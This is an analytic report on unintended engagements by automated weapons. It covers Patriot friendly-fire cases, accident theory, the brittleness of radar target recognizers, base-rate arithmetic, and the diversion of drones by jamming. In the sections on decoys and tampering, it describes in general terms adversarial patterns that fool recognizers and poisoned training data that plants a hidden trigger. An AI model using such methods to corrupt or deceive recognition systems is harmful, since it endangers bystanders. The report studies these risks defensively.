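US Central Command gave a slightly different account, concluding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track, or "ghost track". This may reconcile the two accounts, since radars following the F/A-18 may have produced the track that the operators took for a missile.

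These accounts do not establish whether the F/A-18's IFF was working. Even a valid reply might not have helped, because it clears only the track the system matches it to. Neither a ghost track nor a real ballistic missile has a transponder, so the lack of a reply would not have seemed suspicious.

The Patriot crew in the Tornado case was mistaken about the target. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical director was mistaken about both the target and the weapon, because he had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode. Switching them to semi-automatic mode would have prevented this launch, since making a launcher ready would not have fired it. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and based on hindsight, and doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18.

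The Department of Defense's current directive addresses this kind of confusion. It requires interfaces to be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. A warning that "ready" meant "fire" would have met that standard.

### Why some accidents may be unavoidable

Hawley regards the Patriot shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow. "Normal" does not mean frequent here. It means that a system's own characteristics make an accident inevitable sooner or later, even if nobody can foresee which combination of events will cause it. The argument, as Ding presents it, has three premises and a conclusion:

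1. **Complexity.** In a complex system, many things happen at once and affect each other in unexpected ways, so operators struggle to understand a problem while it is happening.
2. **Tight coupling.** In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, so a small mishap can become a disaster before anyone can intervene.
3. **Conflicting demands on authority.** Tight coupling calls for central control, but complexity calls for decisions by people on the spot who understand the system. An organization cannot fully satisfy both demands.
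4. **Conclusion.** Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will therefore have accidents, however hard people try to prevent them.

To control an autonomous system, an operator must be able to predict what it will do and correct it when it goes wrong, according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016). The complexity in the first premise makes prediction harder, and the tight coupling in the second leaves less time for correction.

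The F/A-18 shootdown is good evidence for the premise about complexity. A launcher setting, an ambiguous order and interference between radars were each manageable, but together they led to a missile launch. The Vincennes may be another example. According to one reconstruction that Ding cites, Aegis automatically gave the Iranian airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received data on the descending Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. Ding replies that the designers should have foreseen the danger of changing track numbers automatically and at least provided an alert.

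The crew in the Tornado case had one minute to act, which shows how tight the coupling can be. A crew can loosen it somewhat by waiting a little longer, which gives them more time to notice an error but increases the risk from a real missile.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave authority to fire to people outside the battery, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask. Hawley says the restriction in effect took Patriot out of the fight. The crew that shot down the Tornado had faced the opposite problem, since they could decide quickly but knew too little about the wider air situation.

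The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the risk does not keep falling. If a weapon has a 10 percent chance of an accident every year, the chance of at least one accident over 20 years is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent, and it approaches certainty as the years go on. But if its users learn enough to halve the risk every year, the chance of ever having an accident stays below 19 percent. Whether accidents are inevitable therefore depends partly on how well organizations learn.

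The Tornado case is also evidence against the claim that nobody could have foreseen the accidents. Ding cites evidence that operational tests had shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training. Pilots already feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars locked on to them so often. Two days after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot fired at a battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft, but killed no one.

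Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. He recalls that an Army investigator later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Perrow's argument still holds, because one can predict that an accident will happen without knowing how. But Hawley's warning makes the shootdowns look more like neglect than bad luck.

### How some organizations avoid accidents

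Researchers who study high-reliability organizations reject the idea that complex, tightly coupled systems must have accidents. Their examples include air traffic control, nuclear submarines and flight operations on aircraft carriers, which are dangerous but have very good safety records. These organizations study their failures, defer to people with expertise and stay wary even when things are going well.

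They also have an answer to the conflict over authority, which is to move decisions between central and local control as the situation changes. For example, a headquarters might normally control every launch but let a battery commander act alone when a missile is seconds away. This works only if the commander has enough experience to know when the system is wrong.

According to Hawley, Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training. Training relied heavily on rote drills, although crews needed practice with ambiguous cases in which the computer might be mistaken. Soldiers also moved to other jobs before they could become proficient. According to *Not by Widgets Alone* in Armed Forces Journal, an Army Research Laboratory team began reviewing the shootdowns in 2004 at the request of a general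 worried about "unwarranted trust in automation".

These failings suggest that the Army could have reduced the risk without a new weapon. Ding doubts that more experience would have helped much, because Patriot's identification problems left crews with little time or information to override its labels. The Tornado case partly supports him. An expert crew might have waited for the track to change, but it would still have received no reply from the transponder.

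It is also uncertain how well the model applies to combat. Ding points out that many of the military operations researchers studied took place outside combat, where commanders could protect safety from competing goals.

Giving experienced people freedom to depart from normal procedures can also cause accidents. In 2017 the commander of the destroyer USS John S. McCain used the ship's navigation system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of its automated functions. Backup mode removed built-in safeguards, and in the confusion that followed, the ship collided with a tanker and ten sailors died.

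### Sagan's reply

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Few organizations have stronger reasons to avoid accidents than those that handle nuclear weapons, but Sagan found many close calls. Ding describes one from 1979, when training data entered the missile warning system. Its computers mistakenly reported a major Soviet attack, and the United States began preparing to retaliate.

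Sagan's main reply to the high-reliability researchers is that organizations often fail to learn from such events. People who report mistakes may be blamed for them, and secrecy keeps lessons from spreading. Leaders may also treat a near miss as proof that the safeguards work. A good safety record can then reflect luck and make people less careful.

Patriot's history supports him. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but none ended in a shootdown. Hawley says the Army was complacent afterward and too ready to rely on automatic mode. Training exercises later showed repeatedly that Mode 4 performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" about why nobody had properly fixed the problem.

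Sagan also warned that extra safeguards can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail. The standby order of 2003 is an example. Commanders introduced it to prevent another mistaken launch, but it meant that an order to get ready had the same effect as an order to fire.

Ding offers a different explanation for why known problems persist. Military software projects often set their requirements early and involve operators only near the end, when changes are expensive. By the time crews discover a dangerous feature, the design is hard to change, and even a highly reliable unit has to work around it. Ding contrasts this with the software that planned flights during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, whose developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. The contrast gives his explanation some support, but the example is a single mission and a planning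 tool rather than a weapon, and Ding doubts that the same approach would suit nuclear command and control.

The evidence from Patriot favours Sagan's view over the more optimistic one. It shows that an organization can know about a danger for years without removing it, though it doesn't prove that either shootdown was inevitable, since different criteria or a different mode could have prevented them. After 2003 the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews to question the system's labels. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script.

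## Errors in machine target recognition, and how an enemy causes them

Engineers wrote the criteria by which Patriot classified a descending Tornado as a missile, so investigators could later read them and see that they were too broad. A learned recognizer has no such written criteria. Developers build this kind of program, usually a neural network, by feeding it thousands of labelled images and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. They don't specify what distinguishes a tank from a lorry, and they may not know which features of an image the answer depends on.

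### From sensor data to a target declaration

The survey *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) divides recognition into two stages. Detection finds the parts of a large image that may contain a target, and classification assigns each part to a category. The survey covers synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image of the ground from radar echoes collected by a moving aircraft or satellite and works at night and through cloud. Recognizers for cameras and infrared sensors can use the same two stages.

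Classification typically leads to a target declaration in four steps:

1. The software cuts out the part of the image with the possible target and represents it as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel.
2. The network combines these numbers with its weights, layer after layer, and produces one raw output for each category it covers.
3. A formula called softmax turns the raw outputs into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.
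4. The software compares the highest score with a threshold. It declares a target if the score is above the threshold and the category is on the target list.

Softmax calculates the score of category *i* as e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(z) over all categories, where z is the network's raw output for each category. Suppose a network recognises only tanks, lorries and buses, and its raw outputs for an object are 4, 2 and 1. The scores are 0.84 for tank, 0.11 for lorry and 0.04 for bus. With a threshold of 0.8, the software classifies the object as a tank. A threshold of 0.9 would reject this object, and it would reject some real tanks as well as objects mistaken for tanks. The best threshold also depends on how rare real targets are among the objects the weapon encounters.

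The softmax scores depend only on the differences between the raw outputs. Outputs of −4, −6 and −7 therefore give the same scores as 4, 2 and 1, although such low values may indicate that the object resembles none of the three categories. If the image shows a drilling rig, softmax still divides the whole score among tank, lorry and bus, because those are the only categories available.

### Why a score of 0.9 does not mean 90 percent

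A recognizer is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. For example, about 90 percent of the objects it scores at 0.9 should belong to the category it assigned. In symbols, P(correct | score = *s*) = *s* for every score *s*.

Softmax does not guarantee this. If the raw outputs in the example double to 8, 4 and 2, the score for tank rises from 0.84 to 0.98. Doubling never changes which category comes first, so the network would make the same classification mistakes, but with higher scores. Training often pushes scores up like this because the usual method keeps rewarding a higher score for the correct label even after that label ranks first.

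Developers can correct the scores after training. They run the network on labelled images it has not seen, compare its scores with how often it is right, and divide all its raw outputs by a constant chosen to make the two match. A constant of 2 would bring the 0.98 back down to 0.84. The correction works only for images like those used to choose the constant.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental targeting program that was right only about 25 percent of the time. He said it was "confidently wrong." HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that the program's developers had trained it to find a single missile from an oblique angle, and the Air Force then used it to find several from almost directly above.

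Reports differ on what the other number, 90 percent, refers to. The headline of *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) presents it as a success rate, whereas a later Military Times account describes it as the program's rating of its own confidence. If it was an earlier test result, accuracy fell when conditions changed; if it was a confidence rating, the program also badly overestimated its own accuracy. The figure comes from an official's spoken summary, which gave no dataset or definition of accuracy, so it is unclear which account is right. An experimental program from 2021 is also poor evidence about current ones.

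### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured its effect on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle from a public dataset, ATRNet-STAR. A network trained on images taken on sandstone and bare soil identified the vehicle type with 96.8 percent accuracy on other images from those two scenes. Its accuracy fell to 22.8 percent in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Random guessing would score 2.5 percent.

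To find out why, Shaya trained further networks on images with either the vehicle or its surroundings blacked out.

| What the network could see | Accuracy in the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

A network shown only the background identified the vehicle correctly three times out of four when the scene was familiar. The ground around the vehicles evidently differed enough between types to identify them. In new scenes, the background lowered accuracy, since a network shown only the vehicle scored eight points higher than one shown the whole image.

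The paper is a preprint by a single author, but its low figure agrees with results from the dataset's creators, whose comparable networks scored between 12.9 and 33.6 percent in new scenes. The high figure may be somewhat inflated, because radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical, and some of the images Shaya held back for checking may have closely resembled training images. The percentages also measure misidentification, not wrong attacks. Mistaking one model of car for another might not affect whether a weapon attacks, but mistaking a bus for a missile launcher would.

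A network can score well on a standard benchmark while relying partly on the background. Modern networks score about 99 percent on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used for more than 25 years. Shaya blacked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of images 128 pixels wide, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and the network still classified 73.3 percent correctly. Researchers had warned about the shared backgrounds in MSTAR as early as 2004.

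The angle from which the radar looks down also affects accuracy, much as in Simpson's account. Shaya gave networks the same number of images in each trial and varied only the angles. Networks trained and tested at a single angle were 83 to 89 percent accurate. Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

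Errors can be worse when the training data has gaps for only some vehicles than when it has the same gaps for all of them. In one experiment, Shaya trained networks on images taken at 15 degrees and tested them on images taken at 60 degrees. When no vehicle type had training images at 60 degrees, accuracy was 22.4 percent. When Shaya added such images for 30 of the 40 types, accuracy on the other ten fell to 9.0 percent, and the networks misidentified 89.5 percent of the images of those ten as one of the 30 types.

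Shaya suggests that the networks had learned to treat the 60-degree view as a sign of the types they had seen from that angle. A user might not notice, because accuracy on those 30 types was 68.6 percent. The paper calls the errors "confident" but reports no confidence scores, so it does not show that the errors would have passed a high confidence threshold.

### Why copies share their mistakes

If an armed force loads the same recognizer into 500 drones, the same image will produce the same score in each. If ten of the drones view a bus from the same direction in the same light and all classify it as a missile launcher, their agreement is hardly better evidence than a single classification. Small differences in viewpoint and sensor noise may prevent the error in a few drones. But if the cause is stable, such as a gap in the training data, the error will recur wherever such buses appear,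 a common-cause failure that affects the whole fleet. One corrected version can also repair the whole fleet, provided that someone notices the error and can get the new software to the drones.

Buying a second recognizer from another developer may not help much. Shaya repeated the experiments with SARATR-X, a network of a different design, first trained on about 180,000 radar images. In the standard tests, it depended on the background even more than the first network, which was first trained on ordinary photographs. With the vehicle blacked out, SARATR-X's accuracy was higher than the first network's by 4.2 percentage points on ATRNet-STAR and 5.9 points on MSTAR. The two networks scored almost the same on whole images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed this difference. The results suggest that the networks share a weakness, but the paper does not compare their errors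 image by image, so they may not fail on the same images.

### Technical remedies

Training on a wider range of conditions may do little on its own to reduce errors. Shaya found no benefit from spreading a fixed number of training images over more angles. At 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, accuracy was 57.9 percent with one training angle and 56.3 percent with three. For targets seen at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0 percent accuracy, while splitting the images between 15 and 30 degrees gave 63.9 percent, because fewer images came from the more useful angle. More images at every angle might still help, but Shaya did not test this.

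SARATR-X, despite its training on a large stock of radar images, also did poorly in the new scenes. Its accuracy was 16.8 percent, against 22.8 percent for the network first trained on photographs. The dataset's creators found the opposite ranking, so it is unclear which network is better, but neither reached 25 percent in either comparison. Removing the background from the images helped more clearly, raising accuracy to 30.8 percent, but about seven answers in ten were still wrong, and the method requires something else to locate the vehicle first.

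A second type of sensor can catch errors that the first cannot. For example, a decoy that reflects radar like a tank may give off no engine heat, so an infrared camera could expose it. The benefit depends on the sensors failing for different reasons. If developers trained a radar recognizer and an infrared recognizer on recordings from the same desert trials, both may rely on features of that desert. A person can also make the second check. Before Romanian F-16s shot down a stray drone over Estonia with a single missile on 19 May 2026, air surveillance had been tracking the drone and it was also identified by eye, according to the Estonian Defence Forces' *Romanian fighter jet downed a UAV in Estonian airspace*.

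Developers can also add software that checks for unfamiliar inputs, perhaps by measuring how far an image lies from the training images or by detecting the very low raw outputs that softmax hides. This works best for objects that look like nothing in the training data. It is less promising for the vehicles missing from Shaya's training data, which apparently resembled familiar ones in exactly the features the network used.

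Shaya proposes a simpler check based on the viewing angle, which the system usually knows. For each candidate type, the software would compare the image's angle with the closest angle in the training images, and refer the case to an analyst if the difference is large. Whether this works depends on which types the software checks. If it checked only the type with the highest score, it would miss most of the errors in the 60-degree experiment, because the networks usually named a type that did have training images at that angle. If it checked all 40 types, it would refer every image at 60 degrees to an analyst, because ten types had no training images at that angle, and many of those referrals would be images the network had identified correctly. Shaya has not tested the rule, and it would not catch errors caused by unfamiliar backgrounds or by vehicles that are absent from the training data.

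A recognizer that abstains gives no answer when its score is low or another check raises a warning. Suppose it classifies 1,000 objects and gets 100 wrong. If it abstains on the 300 with the lowest scores, and 80 of the errors are among them, it makes 20 errors in the remaining 700, or about 3 percent instead of 10. But if errors are no more common among low scores than among high ones, abstaining removes only about 30 errors, and the error rate stays at about 10 percent despite the 300 lost answers. Abstaining on low scores therefore reduces the error rate only when low-scoring answers are more often wrong, and a change of conditions can weaken that link.

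The Department of Defense requires something similar of whole weapons. A weapon that cannot keep an engagement within the intended limits must end it or get more input from the operator. The software can do this only if it detects a problem, and a recognizer that gives the wrong object a high score provides no sign of one. Waiting for an operator also takes time. A drone circling a road may have minutes to spare, but if a Phalanx gun holds its fire on an incoming missile while it waits, the ship may be lost.

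### Decoys and deceptive patterns

An enemy can try to cause deliberately any error that happens by chance. Armies have long used decoys, which imitate a target so that the enemy wastes weapons on them. An attack on an inflatable tank in an empty field usually harms nobody, but a decoy is more dangerous to non-targets when it stands beside a house or draws a weapon away from its target towards something else.

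The loss of the British container ship Atlantic Conveyor in the Falklands War is the best-known example of a diverted weapon. On 25 May 1982, Argentine aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships. The missiles reportedly headed first for a frigate, HMS Ambuscade, which launched chaff, clouds of metallic strips that reflect radar. The missiles then flew on and hit the Atlantic Conveyor, killing twelve people. The ship was carrying helicopters and supplies for the British landing.

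The Argentine pilots probably had no objection to sinking a British supply ship, so the engagement was not clearly unintended on their part. The same thing would have happened if the next ship had been a neutral freighter. Successfully defending one ship with a decoy can therefore endanger another, and the defending crew may have no time to consider where the missile will go next.

Learned recognizers are also vulnerable to adversarial patterns, which are markings or small changes to an image calculated to push the recognizer's score above or below a threshold. A person might hardly notice them. A pattern could hide a tank, which would cause a missed engagement, or make a harmless vehicle score as a target. Because all copies of a recognizer share the same weights, a pattern that works on one is likely to work on the others, and a captured drone would give an enemy a copy to test patterns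 on. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* lists such perturbations and electronic jamming among the conditions a robust system has to withstand.

An enemy may be able to cause errors without a calculated pattern. In Shaya's experiments, changing the setting from bare soil to a factory site reduced accuracy to 23.9 percent. If a weapon's recognizer had the same weakness, parking in a different place would work as a countermeasure, even if the drivers knew nothing about neural networks.

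### Drones pushed off course

Interference with satellite navigation changes where a weapon goes, however well it recognizes targets. Ivo Müürsepp, a lecturer at Tallinn University of Technology, distinguishes two methods in ComplexDiscovery's *Estonia scrambled jets over a drone no official has identified*. Jamming "essentially means shouting over the real signal", so the receiver can no longer work out its position. Spoofing sends the receiver a signal that gives it a false position.

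Suppose false signals make a drone calculate its position as 20 kilometres east of where it really is. It will steer until the false position matches its target, and arrive 20 kilometres too far west. If the drone's orders confine it to a certain square, it will search the wrong square, though the positions recorded in its log will all be within the limit.

Since 2025, drones from Ukraine's strikes on Russia have ended up in Finland and the Baltic states. The best-explained cases are four drones, all carrying explosives, that came down in Finland in March and April 2026 without hurting anyone. Finnish police and border guards concluded that strong jamming in the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown the drones off course, according to Reuters' *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*.

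Long flights make such errors larger. Some of Ukraine's targets were up to 1,000 kilometres from Ukraine, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). A drone that flew 900 kilometres with an uncorrected heading error of three degrees would miss by about 47 kilometres. On 25 March 2026 a drone hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, which is less than 50 kilometres from the Russian port of Ust-Luga, which Ukraine attacked that night.

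The Auvere case also shows how hard it is to establish what happened. The head of Estonia's Internal Security Service said at the time that the drone was Ukrainian. By October, prosecutors had closed the case because the fragments were too damaged for anyone to determine their origin reliably, according to ERR News' *Investigation finds no deliberate activity aimed against Estonia in Auvere drone incident*. In an earlier case from August 2025, investigators found evidence that a drone in an Estonian field came from Ukraine. But ERR News' *Crashed drone in Tartu County* reports that they could not establish its exact route or who was responsible for it ending up there.

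It is also unclear whether Russia diverts the drones deliberately. In May 2026 a drone crashed near an oil storage site in the Latvian city of Rezekne, setting off a political crisis in which the prime minister resigned. A Ukrainian spokesperson then said that Moscow was redirecting drones "on purpose". Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026) largely accepts this claim. The Finnish finding does not support it, because jamming stops a drone from determining its position but does not steer it toward a chosen place. Spoofing could steer a drone, and the Estonian Defence Forces reported both spoofing and jamming on the day of the May shootdown. Deliberate redirection is therefore possible, but the public evidence fits at least as well with the diversions being a side effect of Russia's defence of its ports.

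The incidents continued into the autumn. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) reported in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November. One crossed Lithuania and Latvia before reaching Estonia, and the Estonian defence minister, Martin Herem, said that nobody could give a substantiated explanation. The possible causes he listed for such flights include Russian air defences and human or technical errors in a drone's settings.

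Herem counted 39 drones that had entered Estonia in 2026, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). Six came down there, including the one the Romanian jet destroyed. He compared these figures with the thousands of drones that had attacked Russian targets near Estonia. If there were 4,000, about 1 percent strayed into the country. The 39 arrived on only 12 days. Jamming or wind on a particular night may have affected several drones at once, but Ukraine also launches its drones in waves, which would cause some clustering anyway.

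### Intrusion and tampering

An intruder who gets into a weapon's software or network could cause an unintended engagement without deceiving a sensor, for example by changing the list of targets or deleting a hospital from the list of protected sites.

Tampering can also happen long before a weapon reaches a unit. A supplier's component might contain hidden functions, or someone might slip altered images into the training data. A recognizer could then be accurate on ordinary images but wrong whenever a particular marking appears. Accuracy tests would be unlikely to reveal this, because the testers would not know to include the marking. Checking where data and parts came from is a better defence than repeating those tests.

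The Department of Defense requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement or outside interference. It also requires AI in these weapons to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. These requirements apply to the people who design and buy the weapons, and are not evidence of how well any particular weapon meets them.

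### Why test results do not bind an opponent

A test's overall error rate is the average of the error rates in each condition tested, weighted by the share of trials run in that condition. The testers choose those shares, but in war the enemy partly determines how often each condition occurs.

Shaya's figures illustrate the difference. The network misidentified 3.2 percent of vehicles in familiar scenes and 77.2 percent in new ones. A test with 95 percent of its trials in familiar scenes would give an error rate of 0.95 × 3.2 + 0.05 × 77.2, or about 6.9 percent. An enemy who kept all vehicles in the new scenes would raise the rate to 77.2 percent without altering the recognizer. Ten times as many trials would measure the 6.9 percent more precisely but would not help predict where the enemy will park.

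An opponent who discovers that a certain decoy or type of terrain causes errors has a reason to use it again, so a condition that was rare in the test can become common within weeks. Natural conditions may also differ from those expected, as when wind over the Gulf of Finland is stronger than forecast, but they do not change in response to the weapon's weaknesses.

But opponents can't choose their countermeasures freely. Vehicles have to go where the fighting is, decoys cost money, and jamming can disrupt the jammer's own navigation. An enemy usually wants a weapon to miss, and gains nothing if it hits a bystander unless the incident itself is useful. Testers can therefore list the countermeasures an enemy could realistically use, measure the error rate under each, and report the worst result as well as the average. The Department of Defense partly follows this approach. It wants confidence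 that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and a previously approved autonomous weapon may need a new senior review if the expected countermeasures change substantially.

An enemy may find a condition that nobody tested, so errors in the field can exceed the worst test result. Past experience in the field can also understate the risk. The drone of August 2025 was the first foreign drone found in Estonia, and a planner who relied on that record would not have expected six to come down there in 2026. Part of the increase probably reflects more Ukrainian strikes near the border, but the planner could never control how much Russia jammed signals along the route.

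## Estimating the probability of a wrong engagement

The rate of wrong engagements depends on what you count. The table expresses Patriot's two shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 in five ways. It uses Defense Science Board figures for the 30 days of war, during which Patriot also engaged nine enemy missiles.

| Unit | Number in the war | Wrong engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Sighting of a friendly aircraft | Perhaps 2 million | 1 in a million |
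| Coalition flight | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| One fire unit on duty for one day | 60 × 30 = 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Engagement | 11 | 1 in 5.5 |
| The whole force at war for a year | 30 days | About 24 a year |

All five rates are correct, but they suit different decisions. An engineer comparing two recognizers needs the rate per object seen, and a crew about to fire needs the rate per shot. A commander deciding whether to send a weapon out needs the rate per mission (for Patriot, the nearest equivalent is a day on duty). A government deciding whether to buy thousands of the weapons needs the rate per fleet-year, which is the number of wrong engagements to expect from the whole fleet in a year.

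The rate per shot is a poor measure of safety on its own. If Patriot had engaged 90 enemy missiles instead of nine and still shot down the same two aircraft, the share of wrong engagements would have dropped from 18 percent to about 2 percent.

Converting an error rate per object into a rate per mission or per year requires knowing how many objects the weapon sees and how many missions it flies. If a drone wrongly attacks 1 in every 10,000 non-targets it sees, and sees 200 of them per mission, the chance of at least one wrong attack on a mission is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2 percent. A fleet that flies 500 missions a year would then make about ten wrong attacks a year on average, which may be unacceptable even though the error rate per object seems negligible.

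Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, distinguishes the probability of false alarm, which is the share of harmless items that set off an alarm, from the false alarm rate, which is the number of false alarms per unit of time, area or distance. Testers can calculate the probability for a cargo scanner because it inspects one box at a time. But they can't count all the rocks, sheds and shadows a drone passes over in open country, so they have to use a rate per hour or per square kilometre.

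### Why most declarations can be false

Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, and 10 of them are targets. A recognizer declares 95 percent of the targets and 2 percent of the other vehicles to be targets. On average it makes 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 correct declarations and 0.02 × 990 = 19.8 false ones. Only about a third of its declarations are correct, even though it misclassifies about 2 percent of the vehicles.

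The cause is the low base rate, the share of objects that are targets. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of targets the recognizer detects and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of non-targets it wrongly declares to be targets, then the share of its declarations that are right is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). With 10 targets among 100 vehicles, the same recognizer would make 1.8 false declarations on average, and 84 percent of its declarations would be right. A commander can therefore make declarations more reliable without changing the software by sending the weapon where a larger share of the vehicles are targets. For 95 percent of declarations to be right among the original 1,000 vehicles, engineers would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 2,000.

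The base rate of enemy missiles was far lower in Iraq. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If Patriot had fired at one friendly flight in 4,000, it would have made about ten wrong engagements, more than its nine correct ones.

Cazares gives a similar example from airport security, with invented figures. A scanner detects 90 percent of bombs and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless items. Among 10,100 items, 100 of which contain bombs, it raises 590 alarms, but only 90 of them, or 15 percent, are real. The scanner looks good to its developer, but most of the alarms its operator sees are false. A slower, more expensive scanner then checks the 590 items and raises 108 alarms, 88 of them real. The share of real alarms rises to 81 percent, but the second scanner misses two bombs that the first one detected.

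A high rate of false alarms can also lead to missed engagements, because operators may start to ignore the alarms. In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked an American warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. According to a newspaper report that Cazares quotes, somebody had turned off the ship's audible alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him.

### Moving the threshold

A recognizer with a stricter threshold makes fewer false declarations but misses more targets. Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the share of targets detected and the probability of false alarm at every threshold. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) uses a simple formula for the curve, *f* = *d* / (*d* + *c*(1 − *d*)), where *f* is the probability of false alarm and *d* is the share of targets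 detected. The number *c* measures how well the recognizer separates targets from other objects, and a recognizer with *c* = 1 does no better than guessing.

A value of 931 for *c* reproduces the recognizer in the example with 1,000 vehicles. Here is how the same recognizer would do at other thresholds:

| Targets detected | Probability of false alarm | True declarations | False declarations | Share right |
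|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 9.9 | 95.2 | 9% |
| 95% | 2.0% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 80% | 0.43% | 8.0 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.11% | 5.0 | 1.1 | 82% |

Lowering the detection rate from 95 to 80 percent removes about ten false declarations for every extra target missed, but lowering it further to 50 percent removes only about one. The best rate depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A ship's crew may accept many false declarations because one missed missile could sink the ship, whereas the operators of a drone hunting lorries near a town can accept missing several.

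Real recognizers may not follow this formula exactly, and its numbers are not measurements of any weapon. But changing a recognizer's threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both at once, engineers need a better sensor, better software or more information.

### A weapon that searches an area

A munition with a single warhead needs a different calculation, because its first attack ends the search. If it hits a bus, it can no longer hit the missile launcher two kilometres further on. David Jacques of the US Air Force Institute of Technology modelled such weapons in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (2002). His model starts from the false-target attack rate, *a*, which is the expected number of non-targets per square kilometre that the munition would mistake for targets if it only reported them and kept flying.

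The false-attack rate *a* is the density of each type of non-target multiplied by the chance that the munition mistakes one for a target, summed over all types. Suppose there are 0.2 buses per square kilometre, each with a 1 percent chance of being mistaken, and 0.4 lorries, each with a 2 percent chance. Then *a* = 0.002 + 0.008 = 0.01 per square kilometre. Keeping the types separate also shows that one false attack in five would be on a bus.

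The rest of the model follows in six steps:

1. Divide the searched area *A* into *n* small patches. The chance of a false attack in each patch is about *aA*/*n*.
2. The chance of crossing every patch without a false attack is (1 − *aA*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−*aA*) as the patches get smaller.
3. If the area contains no target, the chance of a false attack is therefore **1 − e^(−*aA*)**.
4. Now place one target in the area, with every location equally likely. The munition reaches it after searching some area *x*, and the chance that it still has its warhead is e^(−*ax*).
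5. The average of e^(−*ax*) over all values of *x* from 0 to *A* is (1 − e^(−*aA*)) / (*aA*).
6. The munition must also recognize the target, which it does with probability *P*. The chance that it attacks the target is therefore ***P*(1 − e^(−*aA*)) / (*aA*)**.

With *a* = 0.01, *A* = 50 square kilometres and *P* = 0.9, *aA* is 0.5. If there is no target, the chance of a false attack is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent. If there is a target, the chance that the munition attacks it is 0.9 × 0.393 / 0.5, or 71 percent.

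These two figures add up to more than 100 percent because they describe different situations. When a target is present, the munition often hits it before meeting something it would mistake for one. A formula from Kish and colleagues puts the chance of a false attack in that case at 23 percent, and in the remaining 6 percent of flights the munition attacks nothing. If the commander's intelligence is only 50 percent likely to be right about the target being there, the overall chance of a false attack is 31 percent, halfway between 23 and 39 percent. Poor intelligence therefore makes a wrong attack more likely even if the munition works as well as before.

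The results change quickly with the false-target attack rate. These figures again use 50 square kilometres and *P* = 0.9:

| False-target attack rate (per sq km) | False attack, no target present | False attack, target present | Attack on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 3% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 39% | 23% | 71% |
| 0.05 | 92% | 66% | 33% |

Jacques reports that earlier analyses had found this rate to be the most critical factor in whether such munitions succeed. Their designers therefore have a military reason as well as a humanitarian one to reduce false attacks.

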